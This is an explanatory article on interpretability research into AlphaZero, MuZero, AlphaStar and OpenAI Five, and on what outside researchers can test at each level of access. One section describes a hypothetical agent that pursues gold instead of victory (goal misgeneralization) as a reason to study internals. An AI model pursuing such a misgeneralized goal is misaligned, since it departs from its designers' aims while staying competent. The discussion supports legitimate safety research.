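# Closed game-playing AI systems and the open reproductions that outside interpretability research depends on

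## The game-playing systems and what it means to study their internals

DeepMind and OpenAI built the game-playing programs AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five between 2017 and 2019. All four learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward (+1 for a won game, say) and adjusts itself so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. The program adjusts a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture, meaning the layout of the arithmetic, can run the network, record the intermediate values it computes for a given input (its activations) and change them to see what happens. DeepMind and OpenAI shared the weights of these systems only with their own staff and a few invited partners. Other researchers worked on substitutes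 such as Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built because DeepMind did not open-source AlphaZero (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, *Chess AI*, 2022). The central question is what people can learn about these closed systems, and how far the substitutes make up for the lack of access.

### The four systems

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described one algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. It learned each game separately by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, also by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gave more reliable figures from a fuller evaluation. After about nine hours of training, the chess version played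 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. The shogi version won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and the Go version won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program. The training games were played on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs). Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, remarked in Scientific American that a program can pick up chess knowledge automatically "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

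AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows from each move. MuZero, introduced in November 2019 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules with a learned model. One function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, so the program can try out moves without playing them in the real game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times that of human testers. The hidden states were trained only to support accurate predictions and did not have to resemble the actual board, which makes them hard to interpret.

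AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player directs up to hundreds of units, sees only part of the map and has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained the network to predict the actions in recorded human games, which alone put the agent above 84% of human players. They then used reinforcement learning. In StarCraft II, plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors: an agent that favours rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of agents, in which the main agents learned to beat everyone and "exploiter" agents learned to find weaknesses. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that after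 44 days of league training AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, above 99.8% of ranked players.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one "hero". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which ran five copies of a single network with about 159 million weights, one copy per hero. Most of that network is an LSTM, a component that carries information forward from earlier moments of the game. During ten months of training, the current version played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The match used a reduced version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some tasks, such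 as the order in which heroes bought items.

### Self-play, policy, value and search

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value $v$ is a single number that predicts the result, where −1 means a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

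In self-play the program plays both sides. At each turn it runs a search, described below, and the search returns its own move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

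The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the game's result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the one the search produced, and the third penalises large weights. The improved network then guides better searches, and the games played with those searches provide better training examples. The training uses no human games.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a program outside the network that tries out lines of play. It works by repeated simulation. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that earlier simulations have tried, choosing at every position the move $a$ with the highest value of

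$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P$ is the probability the policy gives it, and $N$ is the number of times simulations have taken it. $C$ controls how much the search explores, and Maharaj and colleagues note that it grows as the search goes on. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it, and uses the value to update $Q$ for every move along the path.

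For example, suppose that $C$ is 1 and 100 simulations have run. A natural recapture has policy probability 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, which gives it a score of about 0.17. A quiet alternative has probability 0.2, 5 visits and an average value of 0.05, which gives it a score of about 0.38. The next simulation therefore goes to the quiet move. If that move proves weak, its average value falls and later simulations return to the recapture. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, although early in training games it picks moves more randomly for variety.

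### The network and the engine

The complete player, or engine, is the network plus the search, and the search can select a different move from the one the network favors. Silver and colleagues traced one search through a million simulations in a game against Stockfish. On move 30, AlphaZero considered pushing its c-pawn but eventually pushed its d-pawn. The network's policy alone shows the engine's initial preference, which may not be the move it plays.

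Nearly all studies of internals examine only the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, state this restriction explicitly and warn that the policy's top-rated move is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play with search. The restriction makes sense because nobody wrote the network by hand, whereas the search is ordinary code and its developers can log every position it visits.

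MuZero also searches, but its search tree consists of hidden states produced by the network instead of actual game positions. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar used no search-based planning. OpenAI Five also took each action directly from its policy. Both systems used their value output for training, not to guide a search during play. If either agent planned ahead, it did so in its activations.

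### Reading and altering activations

AlphaZero is an unusually good test of whether people can understand what a network has learned. Earlier networks with recognisable concepts had mostly trained on pictures or text produced by people, so the concepts might have seemed human because of the data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in the preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that AlphaZero surpassed human players without seeing any human games.

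Suppose it is White's move, with a white bishop on b2, the black queen on g7, and the diagonal between them open, so White can capture the queen. The chess network that McGrath and colleagues examined has 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square. One question about the network's internals is whether these activations encode the fact that White can capture the queen.

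A probe is a small model trained to answer that. The researcher collects many positions, labels each one "queen can be captured" or "queen cannot be captured" with a simple program, runs the network on them all, and records the activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer. The probe then learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range). The network itself stays frozen. For yes-or-no concepts of this sort, McGrath and colleagues trained on between about 50,000 and 100,000 positions, half of them positive, and scored the probe on positions it had not met.

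A probe's good score needs careful interpretation because the input lists where every piece stands, so it already determines the answer. The network's layers can't add information to the input, but they can rearrange it so that a simple probe can find it. The score is therefore best compared with those of probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. Each convolution in AlphaZero passes information only one square further, so at least five must run before a bishop on b2 can affect the activations at g7. A probe for long-range captures should therefore fail in the earliest layers and improve with depth.

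Even a perfect score would not show that the network uses the fact. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with it. For instance, queens often come under attack in the middle of an exchange, so a probe for attacked queens might score nearly as well by detecting that an exchange is under way. McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation.

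Activation patching tests causation by replacing some of a network's activations with those from another input and measuring how much the output changes. In the example, the researcher creates a second position by moving the black pawn from e6 to e5, where it blocks the diagonal. The queen is still on g7 and the material is the same. The researcher runs the network on both positions and stores the activations, then runs it on the original again, overwriting the activations at g7 in a middle layer with those from the second position. The capture is still legal on the actual board. If the policy's probability for bishop takes queen nonetheless collapses, the network's choice depended on the information in those activations. If the probability hardly changes, either the network does not use that information or it holds a copy on other squares, and the researcher has to patch more widely to find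 out which.

Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it has its own problems. The pawn on e5 affects more than the bishop's diagonal, and a patch may carry over some of those other effects. Facts about a chess position also depend on one another, which makes it hard to change one alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to her own king, who can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. They considered altering the activations that encode the capture of a queen to test whether the network uses that information, but cautioned that this might push the network far outside the range of its training and make its later layers incoherent. Patching reduces this risk because the borrowed values come from a real position, but the result is still a mixture of two positions that the network never produced by itself.

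### Why learned plans and goals matter

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have their own reason to want such experiments. Training shapes what an agent does under training conditions but leaves open what it will do elsewhere, because quite different internal procedures can produce the same moves in training and different ones later.

Two chess networks could be hard to tell apart on ordinary positions even if one only reacts to familiar patterns and the other plans by working through continuations before choosing a move. On a bizarre position, the first might have no suitable reaction, while the second could still find a strong move. The literature contains two claims about this kind of planning. Look-ahead means that the network uses information about future moves on one line of play. Learned search, the stronger claim, means that it compares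 several lines internally before choosing one.

We have some reason to expect at least the weaker one, since AlphaZero's training pushes the policy to imitate the results of a search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well when they cut its search to a single simulation, and suggested that the policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". But a rich enough stock of reactions would produce the same playing strength, and only studying the internals could settle which explanation is right.

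Goals raise a similar problem. OpenAI wanted an agent that wins at Dota 2, but Berner and colleagues also rewarded it for things such as collecting resources, because a reward for winning alone gave too little guidance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network trained this way came to seek gold for its own sake. Nobody watching normal matches would notice, because gathering gold and winning go together. If new rules made gold useless, the agent would keep gathering it just as skillfully. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. An agent that can also plan is more worrying, because its competence would carry over to more situations.

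Tests of behaviour catch only part of this. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), acknowledged that AI systems with very high skill at a task often fail on slightly modified versions of it. OpenAI looked for such failures in April 2019 by opening OpenAI Five to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could exploit it. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but the rate is still about 99% without them. However, all the games were played under Dota's usual rules, where an agent pursuing gold would have looked much like one pursuing victory. A researcher with the weights could look for activations that track expected gold separately from expected victory, alter each in turn, and see which change redirects the heroes.

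## What each level of access allows an outsider to test

A researcher needs direct access to the internals of a Dota 2 agent's network to separate the agent's pursuit of gold from its pursuit of victory. Developers can share recorded games, answers to queries, or data computed from activations without giving that access. In the earlier chess position, where White's bishop can capture the queen on g7, what an outsider can test depends greatly on which of these the developer shares.

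### From published games to weights

Someone with only published games can search them for positions where AlphaZero could take a queen and count how often it did. This can turn up real patterns. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* pointed out AlphaZero's habit of cramping the opponent with a lone advanced pawn, which it and Leela Chess Zero seem to have learned independently. But the games contain only the positions that arose, with one move for each. The whole engine chose that move, so the game record doesn't show what the network favoured before the search.

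Queries to the running system let the researcher choose the position. They can put a black pawn on e5, blocking the diagonal, and see whether the move changes. If the developer also returns the network's policy and value, more becomes possible. McGrath and colleagues estimated what AlphaZero thinks each piece is worth by counting the difference in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens in 100,000 positions. They then fitted weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

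$$\tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

came as close as possible to the network's value output, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of differences. Dividing the knight's weight by the pawn's gives the knight's worth in pawns. DeepMind did this with privileged access, but the calculation needs only positions and value outputs, so anyone able to query the network could have repeated it.

The 3,193 teams that Berner and colleagues counted in OpenAI Five's public trial had narrow query access. They could try any strategy, but they couldn't change the rules or the starting state, and they saw only what the heroes did.

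Processed data gives a first look inside the network. McGrath and colleagues put maps of AlphaZero's activations online, which they made with non-negative matrix factorization. This method arranges a layer's activations in a table $Z$, with a row for each square of each position, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$Z \approx \Omega F.$$

Each row of $F$ is a recurring pattern of activations, called a factor, and $\Omega$ gives the strength of each factor on each square. An outsider might notice a factor that is strong on squares under diagonal attack and guess that it tracks captures. They could check the guess against the other positions on display, but they couldn't add a position designed to refute it. The researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

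With raw activations, outsiders can choose their own concepts and train their own probes, including probes for rival explanations. A file covering 100,000 positions and all 20 layers would hold about 33 billion numbers, or 131 gigabytes at four bytes each. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would take a second file. Rare concepts are hard to test because outsiders can't produce activations for new positions.

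Activation patching needs more than a file, however large. Each of AlphaZero's layers adds something to the activations it receives:

$$\mathbf{z}_{d+1} = \mathbf{z}_d + f_d(\mathbf{z}_d).$$

An outsider with stored activations could copy the values at g7 from the blocked position into the open one, making a mixture $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_d$. To find out what this patch does, they need $f_d(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_d)$ and the output of every later layer. The stored file doesn't contain these outputs because the network never processed the mixture, so somebody has to run the rest of the network on it. A hosted model that accepts interventions would do this on the developer's server. The researcher would send a position, a layer and the replacement values, and get back the changed policy and value.

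With the weights, a researcher can run all these experiments on their own machine, as well as others that a host never planned for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chess concept was useful to another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and measured its improvement on unseen examples. This training changes the weights, so a service that only edits activations couldn't support the experiment. Having a copy also makes later replication safer, because researchers keep the weights even if the developer shuts down its server.

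### Claims about training

To find out when a network learned something, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at different points in training, because the final weights alone don't show this. McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes on a sequence of AlphaZero checkpoints, and for many concepts the probes' accuracy stayed low until around 32,000 training steps.

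Even a full set of checkpoints covers only one run. The same researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the policies after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, where Black's two main replies are a knight move to f6 and a pawn move to a6. Two runs gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and strongly preferred the pawn move. An outsider with every checkpoint from one of the first two runs could easily have concluded that self-play leads to the knight move, and would have needed new runs to discover that the preference was an accident of that run.

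New runs require training code and enough computing power. OpenAI Five is probably the hardest of the four systems to retrain. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about 770 days to do as much computation as the original training. Berner and colleagues also altered the system more than twenty times during training, as they added parts of the game and as Valve, its publisher, changed the rules. They used a procedure called surgery, which builds a network of a different shape while preserving the old one's skill. To test whether the reward or some abandoned version of the game had produced any activations that track gold, an outsider would need the training code, the history of those alterations and the old versions of Dota 2.

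### What DeepMind and OpenAI released

Both companies published a lot about these systems, mostly recorded games and descriptions of the method. The descriptions are valuable, but they don't let outsiders examine the original networks. A team that follows published pseudocode (an outline of a program for human readers) gets a new network, which it can study as closely as it likes.

ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) reported that DeepMind had released sample code for AlphaZero and all the games of its match against Stockfish. Chess.com reported that DeepMind had released only 20 games at first, then 210 out of 1,000. Chess.com is more likely to be right, because it described a specific set of files that readers could download.

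DeepMind later added a version of AlphaZero to OpenSpiel, its open-source collection of games and learning algorithms. According to OpenSpiel's documentation, this version is not the code that produced the paper's results, and its developers did not design it for superhuman chess or Go. When Birchfield alerted other chess programmers to it in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*, one replied that it would produce only a weak AlphaZero.

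The two studies of AlphaZero's internals made some data public. McGrath and colleagues released the factor maps and trees of the network's preferred opening moves, but withheld the weights, code and raw activations, saying that sharing them was technically infeasible. Schut and colleagues published the chess puzzles from their experiment with grandmasters, but withheld the code and AlphaZero's games as proprietary.

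Schrittwieser and colleagues posted pseudocode and files of results, including Atari scores and board-game ratings, with the MuZero preprint. The Atari, chess and Go environments were already open source. To study the model that MuZero learns, researchers at TU Delft trained their own agents using two open implementations (*Code associated with the publication*, 2024).

AlphaStar has the fullest record. The *Reporting Summary* in Vinyals (2019) lists pseudocode for every algorithm, the raw data from 360 online matches, and replays of the evaluation games. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, had already released the software that connects an agent to StarCraft II, and Blizzard distributed the games played by humans. The analysis of the training league used another 130 million games, approximately, between agents, which are not among the released data.

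In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) released an improved version of the network's architecture, the code that prepares the human games, and an agent that learns by imitating them. From about 20 million public games, they kept 1.4 million by stronger players. This release makes AlphaStar's first training stage much easier to study. DeepMind notes that the repository has no code for the reinforcement learning through live play used in later stages, and its description of the contents does not mention trained weights.

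OpenAI put replays of OpenAI Five's games and other supplementary material online, and Berner and colleagues described the architecture and training system in detail.

| System | Method | Games and data | Environment | Code | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Papers, sample code | 210 match games; opening trees and factor maps; puzzles | Chess and Go in OpenSpiel | Small-scale re-implementation | Withheld |
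| MuZero | Papers, pseudocode | Result files | Atari, chess and Go | No known release of the original | No known release |
| AlphaStar | Paper, pseudocode | Match data and replays; human games from Blizzard | StarCraft II interface | Architecture and imitation training (2023) | No known release of the 2019 agents |
| OpenAI Five | Paper | Replays | Dota 2, from Valve | No known release | No known release |

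Outsiders could study games from at least three of the systems. AlphaZero was the only system whose developers released data about its internals, and they processed that data first. Nobody outside could run new probes on the original networks or patch them.

### Invited access to AlphaZero

DeepMind let some people see more of AlphaZero than it published. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and twice British champion, chose the 20 games that DeepMind released first, which suggests that he had seen more of the match than the public. In 2018, the chess news site chess24 reported that he and Natasha Regan, a Woman International Master, were writing a book about AlphaZero called *Game Changer*. The book is about how AlphaZero plays, and Schut and colleagues credit it with detailed analysis of some of AlphaZero's prominent ideas.

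Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues. The team had AlphaZero networks from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps play one another, with 100 games for each neighbouring pair. Kramnik described how the play had changed before he saw the study's other results, so the probes could not have influenced his judgement. His method required only games, but only DeepMind could produce games between these checkpoints. The paper gives 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the last pair, which adds up to 80 games instead of 100. A reader would need the games to find out which number is wrong, but the paper's data statement doesn't include them.

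Lisa Schut, of the University of Oxford, and her DeepMind co-authors had much deeper access, working with AlphaZero's activations, checkpoints and search tree. Their method for finding concepts compares the network's activations along the line of play the search chose with those along lines it rejected. Outsiders couldn't do this even with a large file of activations from ordinary games, because many positions in a search never appear on the board. The four grandmasters who tested the concepts had far less access. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles and studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, but couldn't query it about other moves.

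### Access without releasing the weights

Structured access lets more people run experiments without the developer publishing the weights. The network stays on the developer's servers, and approved outsiders use it through an interface with set limits. In 2025, Schut and colleagues suggested a modest step toward this, in which players could try their own moves in a puzzle and see how AlphaZero replies. A grandmaster could then find out why a natural-looking alternative fails. If the interface also returned the policy and value, outsiders could repeat the estimates of piece values and compare pairs of positions like the ones with the open and blocked diagonals, but they still couldn't train a probe.

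A remote interface that returned activations and accepted changes to them would allow outsiders to use probes and patching. In chess, the researcher would have to choose between patching the network once, to see how its policy changes, and patching it at every position the search visits, to see whether the engine plays a different move. For MuZero, the interface would also have to allow changes to the hidden states in the search tree.

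OpenAI Five might suit this arrangement well. During training, Berner and colleagues ran the game and the network on separate machines, with the game at about half its normal speed. An outsider could run a modified Dota 2 in which gold is useless, send the network the roughly 16,000 values it observes at each step, and receive its actions. By altering the activations that seem to track gold, the outsider could test whether those activations affect what the heroes do. The network's memory complicates this test because a single change can affect actions much later in the game. The outsider would therefore have to compare brief changes with sustained ones.

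The main objection to an interface that returns policies, values and activations is that people can use all three to train a copy of the network. The developer can limit the number of queries, but a probe may require 100,000 positions, so a strict limit would also block legitimate research.

Embedded researchers avoid that problem because they are outsiders given temporary access to work inside the company. They could use checkpoints, retrain networks and start new runs on the developer's computing budget. No other arrangement short of release would let outsiders test how a goal or plan arose in training. But the results are hard for others to check. A reader who doubts the concepts that Schut and colleagues found can study the puzzles, but can't recompute the concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Replication would require the developer to admit a second, independent team and let it publish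 even if it couldn't reproduce the finding.

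## How DeepMind probed AlphaZero for human and new chess concepts

DeepMind used its access to AlphaZero's activations and checkpoints to run two studies of what the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues looked for ideas that human players already have, such as king safety, in a network that had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues then looked for ideas that even the best human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

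### Concepts as functions of a position

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function $c$ that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others count something, such as the difference in pawns, or give a score on a continuous scale. Mobility scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.

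This definition lets a program label any number of positions. The broader concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose evaluation combines hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 functions themselves, mostly for specific features such as forks, pins and pawn structure. Some labels are factual, such as whether a pawn is pinned, but others are closer to opinions. Stockfish's threat score, for example, reflects its programmers' judgement, and another engine would give a different number.

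The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. McGrath and colleagues preferred these to AlphaZero's own games because those change as AlphaZero improves. With a fixed set of positions, any change in a probe's score must come from the network. For each numerical concept, they used 100,000 positions to train the probe, 30,000 to tune it and another 30,000 to test it.

For numerical concepts the probe omits the squeezing function $\sigma$, so $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$. Training minimises

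$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\bigr).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second adds up the absolute values of the probe's weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A layer has so many activations that without this penalty a probe could easily fit accidental patterns in its training positions. With it, the probe has to predict the concept from a small part of the layer.

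The score for a numerical concept is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The researchers rescaled the accuracy on yes-or-no concepts to the same scale, so that random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

The DeepMind researchers trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many checkpoints across a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores on a grid of network depth against training time. Every grid includes two controls, the raw input at layer zero and the untrained network at step zero. As a third control, the researchers replaced the concept with random numbers. Those probes scored zero everywhere, so the good scores for real concepts don't come from probes that can fit anything.

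### Which concepts became readable

The probes' most surprising success was in predicting Stockfish's total score, which combines all its evaluations of a position. Early in AlphaZero's training, the probes could hardly predict it. Their predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onward $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer. For many other concepts, probe scores similarly rose over the first layers and stayed flat after roughly the tenth. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way.

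Probes for whether the side to move is in check or can capture the enemy queen improved over the first few layers, as one would expect from a network that passes information across the board one square at a time. Probes for whether the opponent threatens mate in one move kept improving through the whole network, which the researchers take as a sign of one-move look-ahead.

Other concepts became harder to read in deeper layers. In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, material and imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe scores alone don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

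A few concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns. This may be a limitation of the probes, so a low score is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation per square that is positive only when the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. A probe would need a weight on all 64 squares to read this perfectly, but because of the penalty on weights, it may keep only those for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. The penalty may affect concepts about pawns more because pawns are usually the most numerous pieces on the board.

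A probe's mistakes can also be informative. The researchers examined the positions that produced the largest 0.05% of errors in the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the final network. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search extends through exchanges before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture. The probe failed to predict Stockfish's score in these positions, but its assessment was probably more sensible.

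### Relating concepts to the value output

A concept that can be read from the network may have no effect on what the network does, so McGrath and colleagues also examined how concepts relate to its value output. The piece values they fitted settled near the conventional ones (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) by 128,000 training steps.

This finding is good evidence that AlphaZero's value output had become accurate about material, but it doesn't show that the network adds up pieces using the conventional values. Those values are a rough summary of how much each piece helps a player win, so any accurate predictor of results should give similar ratios when someone fits its predictions to piece counts.

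The same kind of fit with six of Stockfish's scores shows roughly when different scores gained weight during training. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the fitted weights comparable. The weights for material and space were the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, about when probes for many such concepts began to succeed.

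Imbalance is an exception, as it received a tiny weight at 32,000 steps that quickly fell back to about zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last one, so two methods suggest that it plays little direct part in AlphaZero's evaluation. This is probably as close as the study comes to showing which concepts the network uses. Even here, a concept can receive a large weight because it tends to occur with something else that affects the value. For example, players with mobile pieces often also have safer kings and more space, and a fit to existing positions can't fully separate these advantages.

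### How the openings changed

The policy's first moves changed abruptly during training. For about 25,000 training steps, the network gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probabilities. It then quickly gave higher probabilities to the two most popular human choices, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn forward two squares. Four standard replies to the king's pawn move together had 20% of the probability at the start, because all 20 possible replies were about equally likely. By 60,000 steps, they had 80%.

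McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn about material before its openings could change. It did most of that learning between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, just before the change in openings. This explanation is plausible, since a good opening is hard to recognise without some ability to tell who is ahead. But the timing is only suggestive, and it depends partly on how DeepMind set up the training. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network began generating the games. McGrath and colleagues note that a faster or slower rate would have shifted when standard openings appeared.

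Human opening play became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. Entropy measures the variety of first moves, from 0 bits if everyone plays the same move to 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally likely. The entropy of AlphaZero's policy fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison needs caution because only 135 games cover the first four centuries and they come from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner.

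Kramnik separately assessed the same period by studying games between checkpoints. He found that the 16,000-step version valued material crudely and lost pieces in exchanges, while the 32,000-step version valued material soundly. The 64,000-step version was better at judging attacks on the king, and the 128,000-step version could accept a sacrifice, survive the attack and win with the extra material. This order agrees well with the fits to the value output.

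Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before slower positional play. To test this, he chose ten tactical and ten quiet openings, and the team generated 1,000 games from each set for each pair of checkpoints. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points, respectively. The differences are small but in the direction Kramnik expected, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

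### The unexplained later layers

Most of the concepts became no easier to read from the network after about the tenth of its 20 layers. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing features that weren't on the list of concepts tested.

To examine these layers without a predefined list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues used factor maps, extracting 36 factors from each layer, 720 in all. Some of the early factors are fairly easy to interpret. One in the third layer seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Another follows diagonal moves, which in the first layer extend three squares at most. Most of the later factors remain unexplained, and even the clear interpretations come from looking at examples. The researchers recommend confirming them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input and checking that the factor responds as expected.

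### Finding concepts without human labels

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Schut and colleagues instead get their examples from AlphaZero's search. They represent a concept as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in a layer's activations $\mathbf{z}$, and measure how strongly it is present in a position by $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$. When the search ranks one line of play above another, they assume some concept explains the ranking.

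In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks point at Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. Suppose the search examined both plans to a depth of $T$ moves. The network's activations after move $t$ are $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ on the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ on the inferior one. The method then solves

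$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The method finds the simplest direction along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the inferior one at every step. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any locally best solution is also the best overall. A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so a working version also needs a condition that excludes it, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

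For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off later in the chosen line, which left fewer vectors that fit. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In layer 19, the last one before the network splits into its policy and value parts, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. A layer in the policy part showed a similar difference. In the raw input, AlphaZero's games covered 728 directions and the human games 730, so a greater variety of positions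 doesn't explain the result. The researchers treat these counts as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but an extra direction need not correspond to anything a player would recognise as an idea.

In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first checked the method on concepts with human labels. They found vectors from some examples and counted how often the inequalities held on others. In layer 19, they held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. For a randomly chosen direction, they would hold about 50% of the time.

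They also tested whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. They took puzzles on a strategic theme and shifted the activations toward the theme's vector:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}.$$

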